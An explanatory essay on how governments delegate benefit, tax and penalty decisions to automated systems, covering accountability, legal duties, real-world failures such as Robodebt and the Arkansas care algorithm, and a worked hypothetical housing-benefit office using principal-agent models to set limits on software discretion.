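# Delegating Government Decisions to Automated Systems: How to Keep Them Accountable and Open to Revision

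## What it means to give public authority to an automated system

Governments decide many individual cases, such as who gets a housing allowance, how much tax a household owes, and whether a driver pays a fine. For most of the twentieth century, officials judged these cases one at a time. Software now produces many of the decisions, and in some programmes nearly all of them. Husbanken, Norway's state housing bank, pays an allowance to people with low incomes and high housing costs, and in some periods it issues more than 1.5 million decisions a year. A computer produces all of them except the decisions on appeals, according to *Endringar i bustøttelova (handsaming av personopplysningar og automatiserte avgjerder)* (2026), a bill from Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet, the ministry responsible for housing. The computer calculates each result and has no discretion, or freedom to choose among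 several lawful outcomes. *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making* (Weitzenboeck, 2021) dates Norway's fully automated housing benefit to the early 1970s and describes it as the first routine of its kind in the country's public sector.

An automated decision is one that software produces without a person judging the case, or with a person judging it only nominally. Handing decisions to software is a form of delegation, which means giving another person, body or system a limited power to decide that can be taken back. Someone has to build in the limits and a way to take the power back, and most of the practical questions about automated government concern how to do that.

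### The chain of delegation

In a parliamentary democracy, public power reaches civil servants through several steps of delegation. Strøm, Müller and Bergman, in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2003), compared 17 West European countries and distinguished four steps: from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. At each step, a principal delegates to an agent, who usually knows more than the principal and sometimes wants something different. Bovens explains in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that accountability runs along the same chain in the opposite direction. Civil servants and agencies answer to the minister, the minister to parliament, and representatives to voters at elections.

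Software takes over the last step in the chain of delegated authority, where an official would otherwise have looked at the application. Legally, it adds no link to that chain. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) point out in *Automated Discretion* that engineers and data analysts work under the formal powers of ministers and senior managers, who still have to approve each new software application. In practice, control is looser. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and periodically brought ideas to management. The group steered much of the software's development, although it had no formal authority to make decisions.

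Automation also gives suppliers a role in government decisions. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the makers of commercial algorithms often keep the workings secret, sometimes even from the public body that bought them, so the agency knows less than the firm working for it. Other agencies influence decisions through the data they supply. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the details go to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares a child-benefit application for the parents to check. A computer decided 77% of these cases in 2014. The outcome then goes to another body, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. A mistake in the municipality's register can pass through three organisations before any official looks at the family's case.

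### Kinds of system

A rule-based system, such as Husbanken's, applies conditions that people have written. The Finnish benefits agency Kela uses one to refuse social assistance, among other things, to customers who have not submitted bank statements, provided nothing else in the case prevents automated processing. Anyone who can read the conditions can in principle compare them with the statute, but the conditions can be hard to trace in the software. Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in the Dutch child-benefit and income-tax systems almost impossible to trace, because programmers had added to the software for so many years that even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process.

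A learned model is software whose decision pattern comes from data rather than from rules a person wrote. Developers give an algorithm a large set of past cases, each pairing some inputs (such as a defendant's age and criminal record) with an outcome (whether that person reoffended). Training determines which features help predict the outcome and how much weight each one carries, and the finished model applies those weights to new people. Busuioc's recurring example is COMPAS, a commercial product that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. It uses 137 features, and its maker has not published the source code. Researchers have matched its performance with simple models that use two or three features, so the added complexity may not have improved its predictions much.

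An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing and taking actions along the way. Ukraine launched one, Diia.AI, on its public-services portal in September 2025. Fedorov, the minister responsible, presents it in *Diia.AI* as the first national AI agent that provides services as well as answering questions. In an example from OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), a user writes that they need an income certificate and receives it in their personal account. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and it had delivered over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. An agent in the Diia app also issues residence certificates and handles the payment of traffic fines, according to Kyiv Independent's *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*.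 People request these services, and a certificate mostly repeats what a register already holds, so the agent exercises little authority over anyone.

Software of any of these kinds can make a decision or help an official make it. Decision-support software gives an official a score, ranking or recommendation, as COMPAS does for a judge, and the official decides. Some agencies combine the two. At NAV, Norway's welfare agency, the system may grant a benefit, deny an application wholly or partly, or alert a case worker that the case needs attention. In 2020 Busuioc judged that most algorithms in the public sector informed officials and left the final decision to them. Large tax and benefit agencies, however, had already automated many final decisions. Computers settled about 90% of the 11 million Dutch income-tax returns each year.

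An official's signature on a decision does not show whether the official or the system made it. Weitzenboeck cites guidelines from the European data protection authorities, under which human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The way Dutch student grants were awarded in the early 1980s would probably have failed that test. Officials were formally responsible for each award, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed (Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002).

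### From the counter to the design office

Twenty years earlier the same officials had judged students in person. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. He argued that public policy is in important ways "made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". The Dutch grants officials knew most of their students, sometimes rang to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

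Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step required standardising the steps before it, and in 1986 a new statute set out the assessment in such detail that staff only had to type in the forms. A person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. Later, applicants entered their own data, and the typing jobs began to disappear too. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, an organisation whose core staff design and maintain software and handle no individual cases.

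The change was more abrupt for traffic fines. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law, and cameras and a central computer replaced the police officer who might have let a driver off with a warning. Under the old system a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this.

Automation shifts discretion from the officials who handle cases to the people who design the software. Designers have to decide what a statute's vague terms mean and which definitions to use, so Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the new policy makers. When designers encoded the travel-expenses rules for Dutch students, they chose one reading of the law, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a rule gets every case it applies to wrong, while an official who misreads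 it gets only their own cases wrong.

The older practice of officials deciding cases at a counter should not be idealized. Research that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A half-automated office may therefore be worse than one that is fully automated or not automated at all. The drawback of full automation is rigidity, since the software cannot account for circumstances that nobody foresaw.

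The account also covers only agencies that decide thousands of routine cases under if-then rules, and does not settle whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. According to later Dutch research that Zouridis and colleagues review, staff even in these large agencies kept some room for interpretation, and the technology mainly hid it.

### Who answers, to whom and for what

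Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum (such as a minister, a court or an audit office). The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a system's code is therefore not enough for accountability if no particular body examines the code and judges the agency by it. Consultation before a launch is not accountability either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

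Finding the actor is difficult in any large organisation, because a policy passes through many committees and desks, and some of the people involved have left by the time it fails. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Forums usually deal with this by holding the organisation liable, or by starting with the minister or director at the top, who can then question subordinates. Both approaches suit automated decisions quite well, because neither depends on finding the programmer who wrote the faulty code. The software cannot be the actor, and Busuioc places responsibility on the people who supply a system, the managers who adopt it and the officials who rely on its output.

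The forums differ in what they examine and what they can do. A court tests legality and can bind the agency, although it is not a principal in the chain of delegation. Auditors look at spending and, increasingly, at effectiveness. An ombudsman can expose a failure but in most countries must leave enforcement to parliament, which can pressure the minister. Consequences range from an amended decision or a fine to a minister's resignation.

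An actor has more to account for when software is involved. Busuioc argues that when an algorithm supports a decision, a forum has to examine both how the algorithm reached its output and what the official then did with it. A forum that cannot get this information has little basis for questioning the actor or passing judgement. In one Wisconsin case, a trial judge referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing a defendant to six years in prison and five of supervision. The maker withheld the scoring method as a trade secret, so neither the court nor the defendant had seen it. The state's supreme court found no breach of the defendant's right to due process.

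### What the law requires of any public decision

Administrative law supplies many of the standards that forums apply. The details vary by country, and continental systems rely more on written statutes than common-law systems do, but a few duties recur. A public body must have the legal power to make a decision and must use that power for its proper purpose. It must prepare the decision carefully, base it on relevant reasons, treat like cases alike, and keep any burden it imposes proportionate. It must also give the person concerned a fair chance to be heard.

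Finally, someone else must be able to review the outcome. Under Dutch law, a citizen first objects to the agency itself and can then go to court. In judicial review, a court checks whether a public decision was lawful, rational and fairly made. Merits review is an appeal that goes further, because the reviewer may remake the decision.

These duties apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. Software can fulfil some of them well, especially equal treatment, but others must be planned for. A government can easily overlook even the legal power, as Norway's did with Husbanken. European data protection law, which Norway incorporated in 2018, requires a specific legal basis for decisions based solely on automated processing. In March 2026 Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet told parliament that the bank still had no such basis and proposed a statutory provision to create one.

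### What a government can revise

Revisability is the practical ability to change a single decision, the rule behind it, or the delegation itself. Changing one of these does not change the other two.

Even a single decision can be hard to reverse fully. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff could not delete a retracted decision once the software had stored it as a code. They could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate, and by then another agency might already have used the data.

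In the travel-expenses case, the court rejected the designers' reading of a rule. This meant the agency's software had a fault that affected every student in the same position, including those who had not complained.

Revising the delegation means taking the power back from the system or granting it on new terms. Australia took it back when it ended Robodebt, its automated scheme for claiming welfare debts. Norway's bill would keep the computer in place and give its authority a clearer basis.

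### An invented housing-benefit office

A hypothetical example, in which all the figures are invented, puts numbers on these choices. A housing-benefit office decides 200,000 applications a year and can leave them to its staff or hand them to an automated system.

| Errors in a year | Staff decide | System decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrongful grants | 8,000 | 1,000 |
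| All errors | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of all applications | 8% | 5% |

The system makes 6,000 fewer errors overall than staff, with 7,000 fewer wrongful grants but 1,000 more wrongful refusals. The government therefore saves money, but more eligible households go without the benefit. The errors may also become more visible, because a household that loses its benefit has a reason to complain, while one that receives too much usually doesn't. The share of errors that give someone a reason to appeal rises from half when staff decide to nine in ten when the system does.

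At this invented office, reopening individual cases could correct up to 9,000 wrongful refusals a year, provided the people affected came forward or the office sought them out. If one faulty rule caused many of those refusals, changing it would prevent the same refusals next year but would not reverse this year's. Returning all the work to staff would mean 1,000 fewer households wrongly refused each year, but 7,000 more wrongful grants.

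## Deciding which decisions to automate

An agency considering software for a task should first ask whether to use it at all. Leaders of American states too often skip this question and start with how to introduce the software, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). Five questions can help an agency decide. Does a rule fix the outcome, or does the law leave it to judgment? How much harm does an error do, and can anyone undo it? Would the person affected notice the error? How many cases could a single fault affect? How well do officials decide the same cases now?

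### Rule, prediction or judgment

Husbanken's housing allowance is an easy case, because the law leaves the agency no discretion and anyone with the file can check the result. The agency still has to make sure the software applies the rules as the law sets them. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe a benefits system in Colorado that ended some breast cancer patients' cover under Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). It applied income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised.

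Decisions about care needs are harder to automate. Until 2016, Arkansas sent nurses to the homes of disabled residents to assess how much help each of them needed. The state then hired a company to build an algorithm to do this, and the algorithm cut the home care of an amputee who was missing a foot because he had no "foot problems". A nurse would be very unlikely to make that mistake. The help a person needs depends on more circumstances than anyone can list in advance, which is one reason some legislatures forbid agencies to automate discretionary decisions.

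Some decisions that look like judgment are largely prediction. An American bail judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial based on what the defendant would do if released. Researchers can test forecasts about released defendants against what those defendants later do, but no data can show how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail. An agency can use a machine-learning model for the forecast and still let a legislature or a judge decide how much risk is acceptable.

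### How bad an error is, and who would notice

How serious an error is depends partly on how long the harm lasts. A household that is paid its benefit in full three months late loses much less than one that is evicted in the second month. In Arkansas, severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a way to reach the toilet, and no later payment could make up for that.

People who receive a wrong decision often cannot tell that it is wrong. The Arkansas recipients saw their hours fall, but officials could not explain the cuts because they did not know how the system worked. Travellers on the American No-Fly List had even less information, because for years the government would not tell people whether they were on it. The matching software also confused similar names. In 2004 the government wrongly listed Rahinah Ibrahim, an architect and academic, and a federal judge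 concluded only ten years later that she should never have been on the list.

Complaints and appeals are therefore a poor measure of errors. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, point out that the share of decisions reversed on appeal leaves out everyone who was wrongly refused and never appealed. Where people cannot recognise an error, the agency has to look for errors itself, for example by rechecking a random sample of decisions. An agency that will not pay for these checks should not automate the decision.

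### Many cases, one fault

Errors that share a cause are harder to plan for than independent ones. If each of the 200,000 yearly applications to the hypothetical housing-benefit office independently runs a 4.5% risk of wrongful refusal, the system will wrongly refuse an average of 9,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about 93. The total will fall between 8,800 and 9,200 in about 95 years out of 100, so the office can staff its appeals desk for that range.

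Now suppose that all the wrongful refusals come from one fault. It has a one-in-five chance of occurring in any year, and when it occurs it wrongly refuses 45,000 households. The average is still 9,000 a year, but a typical run is four quiet years and one disaster. (These figures are invented too.)

A shared fault also harms the same people repeatedly. An applicant whom one official misjudges can reapply and may get a different official. If the software misreads the accounts of self-employed people, a self-employed applicant will fail every time. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a welfare system can disadvantage a group in a way that shows only across many decisions. A household that sees only its own letter cannot detect the pattern. Governments that buy the same product can also share its faults. When Calo and Citron wrote, New York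 was still using the algorithm that a court had stopped in Arkansas.

However, a shared fault can be much easier to repair than scattered errors once someone finds it. If one misread rule caused 6,000 of the invented office's 9,000 wrongful refusals, the office could correct the rule and use the computer to find and recalculate all the affected files. Households that never complained would also get their money. The 8,000 wrongful refusals that staff make share no identifying feature, so someone would have to reread every refusal to find them.

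An agency can make up for a fault afterwards only if its stored data show whom the fault affected and money is an adequate remedy. Arkansas met neither condition. Officials and the software company blamed each other and could not say how to correct the system, and nobody could give back the lost hours of care. A cash benefit with good records is much safer to automate.

### How well officials decide

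*Assessing Automated Administration*, by Coglianese and Lai, starts from the well-documented errors and biases of human cognition and group decisions, rather than from the ideal official with whom critics of automation sometimes compare software. These flaws have at times led public bodies into major tragedies. A working paper co-written by the economist Mullainathan describes similar flaws in American criminal justice, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge varies from day to day. A fixed set of rules or a fixed model gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it removes this kind of unfairness, though it may introduce others.

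In an early large test, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a learned model with judges on past bail cases and found that the model could substantially outperform them (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018). The comparison is difficult because nobody knows which of the jailed defendants would have committed crimes if released. A fair test must also hold the release rate constant, since a judge who jails more people will see fewer new crimes without being any better at spotting who is dangerous. In the 2017 working-paper version, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded that judges treat irrelevant differences between cases as informative.

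Later research examines what happens when a judge and an algorithm work together. American bail judges often receive an algorithm's recommendation, and they frequently override it. At a given release rate, overriding reduces misconduct only if the judge predicts it better than the algorithm does, so the effect can differ from one judge to the next. The bail study shows what a good model could do with past cases, but the system an agency buys may perform worse. Calo and Citron report that a fraud-detection system in Michigan was wrong 85% of the time. An agency therefore needs to compare the system's decisions with those of its own staff, using its own cases.

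It also has to decide how much each kind of error matters. The invented office's staff make 8,000 wrongful refusals and 8,000 wrongful grants a year, while the system makes 9,000 wrongful refusals and 1,000 wrongful grants. Let *r* be the number of wrongful grants that do as much harm as one wrongful refusal. Measured in wrongful grants, the system's errors do 9,000*r* + 1,000 of harm and the staff's do 8,000*r* + 8,000. The two are equal when *r* = 7.

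| Weight of a wrongful refusal (*r*) | Harm if the system decides | Harm if staff decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 28,000 | 32,000 |
| 7 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 91,000 | 88,000 |

If a wrongful refusal counts as more than seven wrongful grants, the system is worse than staff even though it makes 6,000 fewer errors. A weight of ten is plausible for housing, because a wrongful refusal costs a poor household as much money as a wrongful grant costs the public, and the household may also lose its home.

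The break-even point moves if the office can undo errors. Suppose quick appeals repair half of the wrongful refusals under either arrangement, leaving 4,500 and 4,000. The system is then worse only when *r* exceeds 14. Coglianese and Lehr explain that with many learned models an agency can also set its preferred ratio of false positives to false negatives. They warn that an agency could use this setting to quietly tilt the model against claimants. A minister could also use it openly to reduce wrongful refusals by accepting more wrongful grants.

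### The legal case for automation

Coglianese and Lehr concluded that American constitutional and administrative law leaves room for decisions by learned models. One possible obstacle is the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may hand power to an agency only with an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the public interest. A learned model needs an objective function, which states precisely what quantity it should maximise or minimise. Coglianese and Lehr reason that a goal this precise must satisfy the test, since courts have accepted much vaguer ones.

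Courts are more suspicious when Congress delegates to private parties, who may pursue their own interests. Coglianese and Lehr answer that an algorithm has no interests of its own and optimises what officials tell it to. They compare it to the thermometer a food regulator uses to determine how cold to store fish. Officials can reject an algorithm's output, change its settings or switch it off.

The comparison with a thermometer is the weak point of the argument, because anyone can check one thermometer against another. Arkansas officials and their suppliers admitted in court that they had missed errors in their system, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find them. They could have switched the system off at any time, but had no way of knowing that they should. Coglianese and Lehr accept that officials often could not supervise a fast system as it runs and would have to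 step in afterwards. The argument therefore establishes that American law does not forbid automation as such, but the agency still has to find out, for each system, whether officials really control it.

Coglianese and Lehr treat legality as only one criterion. In the later *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese suggests that responsible use of machine learning might even serve expertise and democratic accountability better than present practice, though he worries about a loss of empathy.

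### Decisions reserved for people

*The Non-Delegable Core* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that some functions of government must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a similar claim in the 1970s, arguing that computers lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and Hand argue instead that an agency can log and inspect what a system does, but the system cannot bear responsibility for the result, even if the result is excellent.

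Engin and colleagues put four kinds of decision in this core: those that determine fundamental rights, those that use coercive power, those with irreversible consequences, and those that need moral judgment nobody can fully specify beforehand. An accountable person must take part in making each decision. In their view, supervising from a distance or reviewing the output later is not enough. Having a second AI system check the first does not help either, because the chain of authority still does not end in a person.

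One objection is that people already made the decision when they wrote the rules or set the objective, and the software only carries it out. Engin and colleagues answer that decisions in the core are those nobody could settle in advance, so the people who wrote a framework cannot have decided a case they did not foresee. This answer works well for moral judgment in unusual circumstances, such as whether to take a child into care, but not for a speeding fine. A fine is coercive, but the legislature set the speed limit and the amount beforehand, and an ordinary case leaves nothing to judge.

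Another objection is that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. Engin and colleagues concede this but say that these qualities improve what a system does without changing who answers for it. But a minister already answers to parliament for thousands of decisions she never saw, so responsibility does not seem to require presence in every case. A person on the spot adds the ability to respond when the rules have missed something. That is a good reason to keep people in some decisions, but it is a claim about the quality of decisions, which Engin and Hand wanted to avoid relying on.

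The core is also very wide. Engin and colleagues give a single welfare determination as an example of a decision that may belong in it, which, taken literally, could return all of Husbanken's calculations to officials. In the invented office, that would mean 6,000 more errors a year. Engin and colleagues accept that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes, and they leave the exact boundary in each field to later work. It is easier to defend a narrower core, limited to decisions that depend on circumstances no rule foresaw and that cause irreparable harm.

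Engin and Hand also describe an "Accountability-Capability Paradox", in which the better a system performs, the less anyone can meaningfully second-guess it and the stronger the pressure to let it decide. Engin and colleagues illustrate this with Robodebt, where the Australian government gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later proved unlawful. Robodebt is an odd example of pressure from good performance because it worked so badly, although Engin and colleagues say that perceived capability alone can have the same effect.

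Money probably matters at least as much. Calo and Citron think the most plausible reason American agencies automate is that legislatures have given them too few resources. Bail judges often override the systems they use, which suggests that deference is not inevitable. But deference is a reasonable prediction for an office where the system is nearly always right and checking it takes time. Such an office should decide which decisions to keep for people before the system has built up a good record.

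### Whether automation weakens an agency's claim to authority

Calo and Citron argue that automation can undermine the reason for giving agencies power, and that better procedures might not solve this problem. American legislatures delegate to agencies because agencies have the expertise and flexibility to deal with a complicated world. An agency gives up both when it buys a system that it does not understand and cannot adjust when conditions change. Congress would then not need the agency, because it could hire the software company itself.

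They want government agencies to adopt technology, but only where it strengthens the reasons for having an agency. One of their positive examples is a model that helped the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina identify officers at risk of using excessive force. The model improved prediction, and misconduct fell afterward.

Their evidence comes largely from lawsuits, and they acknowledge that these may show only the worst failures, or only a few of many similar ones. They also concede that officials could in theory become experts in their systems and build in room for discretion, though two decades of experience have made them sceptical that officials will. The argument is strongest for decisions like care assessments, where the legislature relied on an agency's judgment. It is weaker for a benefit that the statute reduces to arithmetic, because the agency's authority then rests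 mainly on applying the law correctly.

Even then, accuracy is not enough to justify automating a decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy as a belief among the people governed that power is exercised rightfully, and argues that a system can perform well without earning that belief. Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think it a mistake to equate legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy or efficiency. They judge it by consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. On either view, the hypothetical office could not justify its system by its 6,000 fewer errors alone. It would also need the legislature's approval and reasons that a refused household could understand.

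### Weighing a benefit decision

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set out a test that American courts use to decide how much procedure a person is owed before the government takes something away. A state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his benefits stopped. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court ruled against him after weighing three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure together with the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

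Suppose the housing-benefit office's system proposes to stop a household's payments. The balancing test fits this decision better than a first application, because Eldridge's case concerned a benefit already being paid. The household has a strong interest in keeping its payments. The Court found Eldridge's interest weaker than that of the recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. In *Goldberg*, Justice Brennan's opinion required a hearing before a state ended public assistance to people who might have nothing else to live on. A housing benefit for people on low incomes is closer to *Goldberg*.

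The measured risk of error depends on which decisions are in the denominator. In *Mathews*, the parties offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions, according to the opinion reprinted by the Social Security Administration. The Court remarked that "bare statistics" are rarely a good measure of fairness.

The invented office has the same difficulty. Its system wrongly refuses 4.5% of all applicants and its staff 4%, so the staff look better. Suppose 52,000 of the 200,000 applicants are ineligible. The system then refuses 60,000 people, 15% of them wrongly, while staff refuse 52,000, 15.4% of them wrongly. As a share of refusals, the system's errors are slightly lower. Coglianese and Lehr infer from past cases that courts would probably accept an error rate below 5%, but found no clear line above it. One court described a rate of almost 19%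 as slight, and a judge elsewhere described a rate of less than 12% as high.

The value of a hearing depends on what is in dispute. In *Mathews*, the Court thought a hearing would add little because the decision usually depended on doctors' written reports, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was credible. A hearing likewise adds little when the housing office's computer only has to compare a registered income with a limit, but it can add a great deal when the dispute is about whether a former partner still lives in the flat.

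The cost of hearings counts in the government's favor, and the Court observed that money spent on them may leave less for deserving claimants. Hearings for all 200,000 applications would be very expensive, but the office would need to hold them only when someone contests a cut-off.

Mashaw objects in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that this balance deals with questions of technique and neglects questions of value. His objection matters for automation because the Court shaped its procedure around "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and software is most likely to make mistakes about households with rare circumstances.

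For this office, the balance supports letting the system grant benefits without a hearing, since a grant takes nothing from the applicant. It also supports automatic cut-offs based on undisputed figures, provided the household gets notice and time to object. If the facts are disputed, a person should hear the household's case before the benefits stop. Coglianese and Lehr, though optimistic, concede that *Goldberg* might still prevent states from relying on machine learning for welfare benefits.

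## Deciding how much discretion the system gets

An agency that automates a decision must also decide how much discretion to give the software. A housing-benefit system could grant and refuse claims, only grant them, or decide any case up to a certain sum. Principal-agent theory deals with the same choice for human delegates. Economists developed the theory from around 1970 to analyse relationships such as those between managers and employees or patients and doctors.

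### Why delegates depart from what their principals want

A principal usually delegates because someone else knows more or has more time, and this makes the delegate hard to control. Part of the difficulty is hidden information, as when a caseworker who has visited a flat knows whether a former partner still lives there and the minister does not. The rest is hidden action, where the principal sees a result but not the work behind it. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, writes the result as *x* = *e* + ε, where *e* is the delegate's effort and ε is everything outside the delegate's control. The principal therefore cannot be sure whether a bad result came from a careless delegate or a difficult year.

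Neither problem would do much harm if the principal and the delegate had the same aims. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, Mathew McCubbins gives three conditions for a principal to lose from delegating: the delegate can act without asking first, their interests conflict, and the principal has no effective check afterwards. The "ally principle" concerns the second condition and holds that, all else equal, a principal should give more authority to those who share its preferences. In *Delegating to Enemies*, Gersen and Vermeule (2012) call it an axiom of institutional design.

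Even a system that shares the government's aims may decide badly because it is wrong about the facts. For example, a benefit system built only to pay the correct amount will pay the wrong one if the income register is out of date. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a person and an AI system with identical values but different beliefs. Letting the system decide every problem makes sense only if the person would adopt its expectations completely, a condition the paper calls total trust.

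### A model of limited discretion

Holmström put the choice into mathematical form in 1977. Let θ be the right decision in a case, for example the right amount of help on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the delegate sees θ, but it prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. A positive *b* means it always wants to give somewhat too much. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

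A principal who does not delegate has to set one amount for everybody. The best choice is the average, 1/2, which gives an expected loss equal to the variance of θ, 1/12 or about 0.083. With full delegation, the delegate always chooses θ + *b*, and the loss is *b*².

The principal can also let the delegate choose any amount up to a cap, *c*. A cap changes the decision only when the delegate would otherwise exceed it, which happens when θ is greater than *c* − *b*. The best cap equals the average right amount in those cases, which is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

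The loss has two parts, divided at θ = 1 − 2*b*. Below that point, the delegate chooses freely and the loss is *b*² in each case, which contributes (1 − 2*b*)*b*². Above it, the decision is always 1 − *b*, and the error ranges evenly from −*b* to *b*. Integrating its square gives 2*b*³/3. The total loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, for any *b* up to 1/2.

| Bias (*b*) | No delegation | Full delegation | Cap at 1 − *b* |
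|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.4, full delegation is almost twice as bad as paying everybody the same amount, but delegation with a cap is better than either. With a bias of 0.1, the cap makes little difference. The permitted range shrinks as the bias grows, and at 0.5 the delegate always chooses the cap, so it no longer has any discretion.

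*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Holmström with proving that an interval of permitted decisions is optimal under these assumptions. For other distributions of cases, a different rule can be optimal. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the right amount is 0.4 in half the cases and 0.9 in the other half, and the delegate always wants 0.1 more. If the principal permits only those two amounts, the delegate picks the right one every time. Under the best cap, which is 0.9, the delegate pays 0.5 when the right amount is 0.4, and the average loss is 0.005. A benefit with a few fixed rates also restricts decisions to specific amounts.

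Jia also shows that a principal who knows only the average case, and wants protection against the worst possible mix of cases, should choose the cap at random. A random cap beats every fixed cap because no single mix of cases is the worst for all caps. This approach has little use in a benefits office, which would struggle to justify randomly giving identical households different maximums.

### What a cap looks like in a benefits office

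The simplest equivalent in public administration is a maximum sum. The system decides awards up to the limit, and an official decides larger ones. This suits a system that tends to award too much, because the limit has to restrict the system in the direction in which it tends to err.

The invented housing-benefit office has the opposite problem. Most of its system's errors are wrongful refusals, so the office should limit refusals, perhaps by letting the system grant applications but not refuse them.

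Suppose again that 52,000 of the 200,000 applicants are ineligible. The system would grant 140,000 applications itself and send staff the 60,000 it would otherwise have refused, of which 9,000 come from eligible households. When staff decide every application, they wrongly refuse 5.4% of eligible applicants and wrongly grant 15.4% of ineligible ones. If their error rates are the same for these 60,000, they will wrongly refuse about 490 households and wrongly grant about 7,850 applications. All these figures are invented.

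| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| System decides everything | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| System grants, staff decide the rest | 490 | 8,850 | 9,340 |

The limit removes nearly all the wrongful refusals, but it also raises the number of wrongful grants from below what it would be if staff decided everything to 850 above it. It is better than full automation for anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least as harmful as a wrongful grant. (The two options break even when a wrongful refusal is counted as 0.92 times as harmful.) Staff also read only 60,000 files instead of 200,000.

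The estimate of 490 is optimistic. Files that are hard for the system are probably harder than average for people too, and the staff who receive them know that the system would have refused. Whether they judge each file independently depends largely on how much time they have.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but is informed enough to do so only with probability *E*. Otherwise, she does best to accept the proposal, because an alternative picked blindly could be much worse. A subordinate who finds a good project with probability *e* therefore decides in (1 − *E*)*e* of cases without any formal right to. Software nearly always has a proposal, so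 *e* is close to 1, and the software's real authority depends almost entirely on how often the official is informed.

Suppose the invented office has ten officials for the 60,000 files, each with 1,600 working hours a year. That allows 16 minutes per file. If a proper examination takes 80 minutes, they can examine one file in five and must accept the proposed refusal in the others. Wrongful refusals fall only from 9,000 to about 7,300. The officials have formal authority over all 60,000 decisions but real authority over only 12,000. The office would need fifty officials to have real authority over all of them.

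Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift control to subordinates, including overload, urgency, and dividing the right to intervene among several superiors. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system can also acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the formal sign-off.

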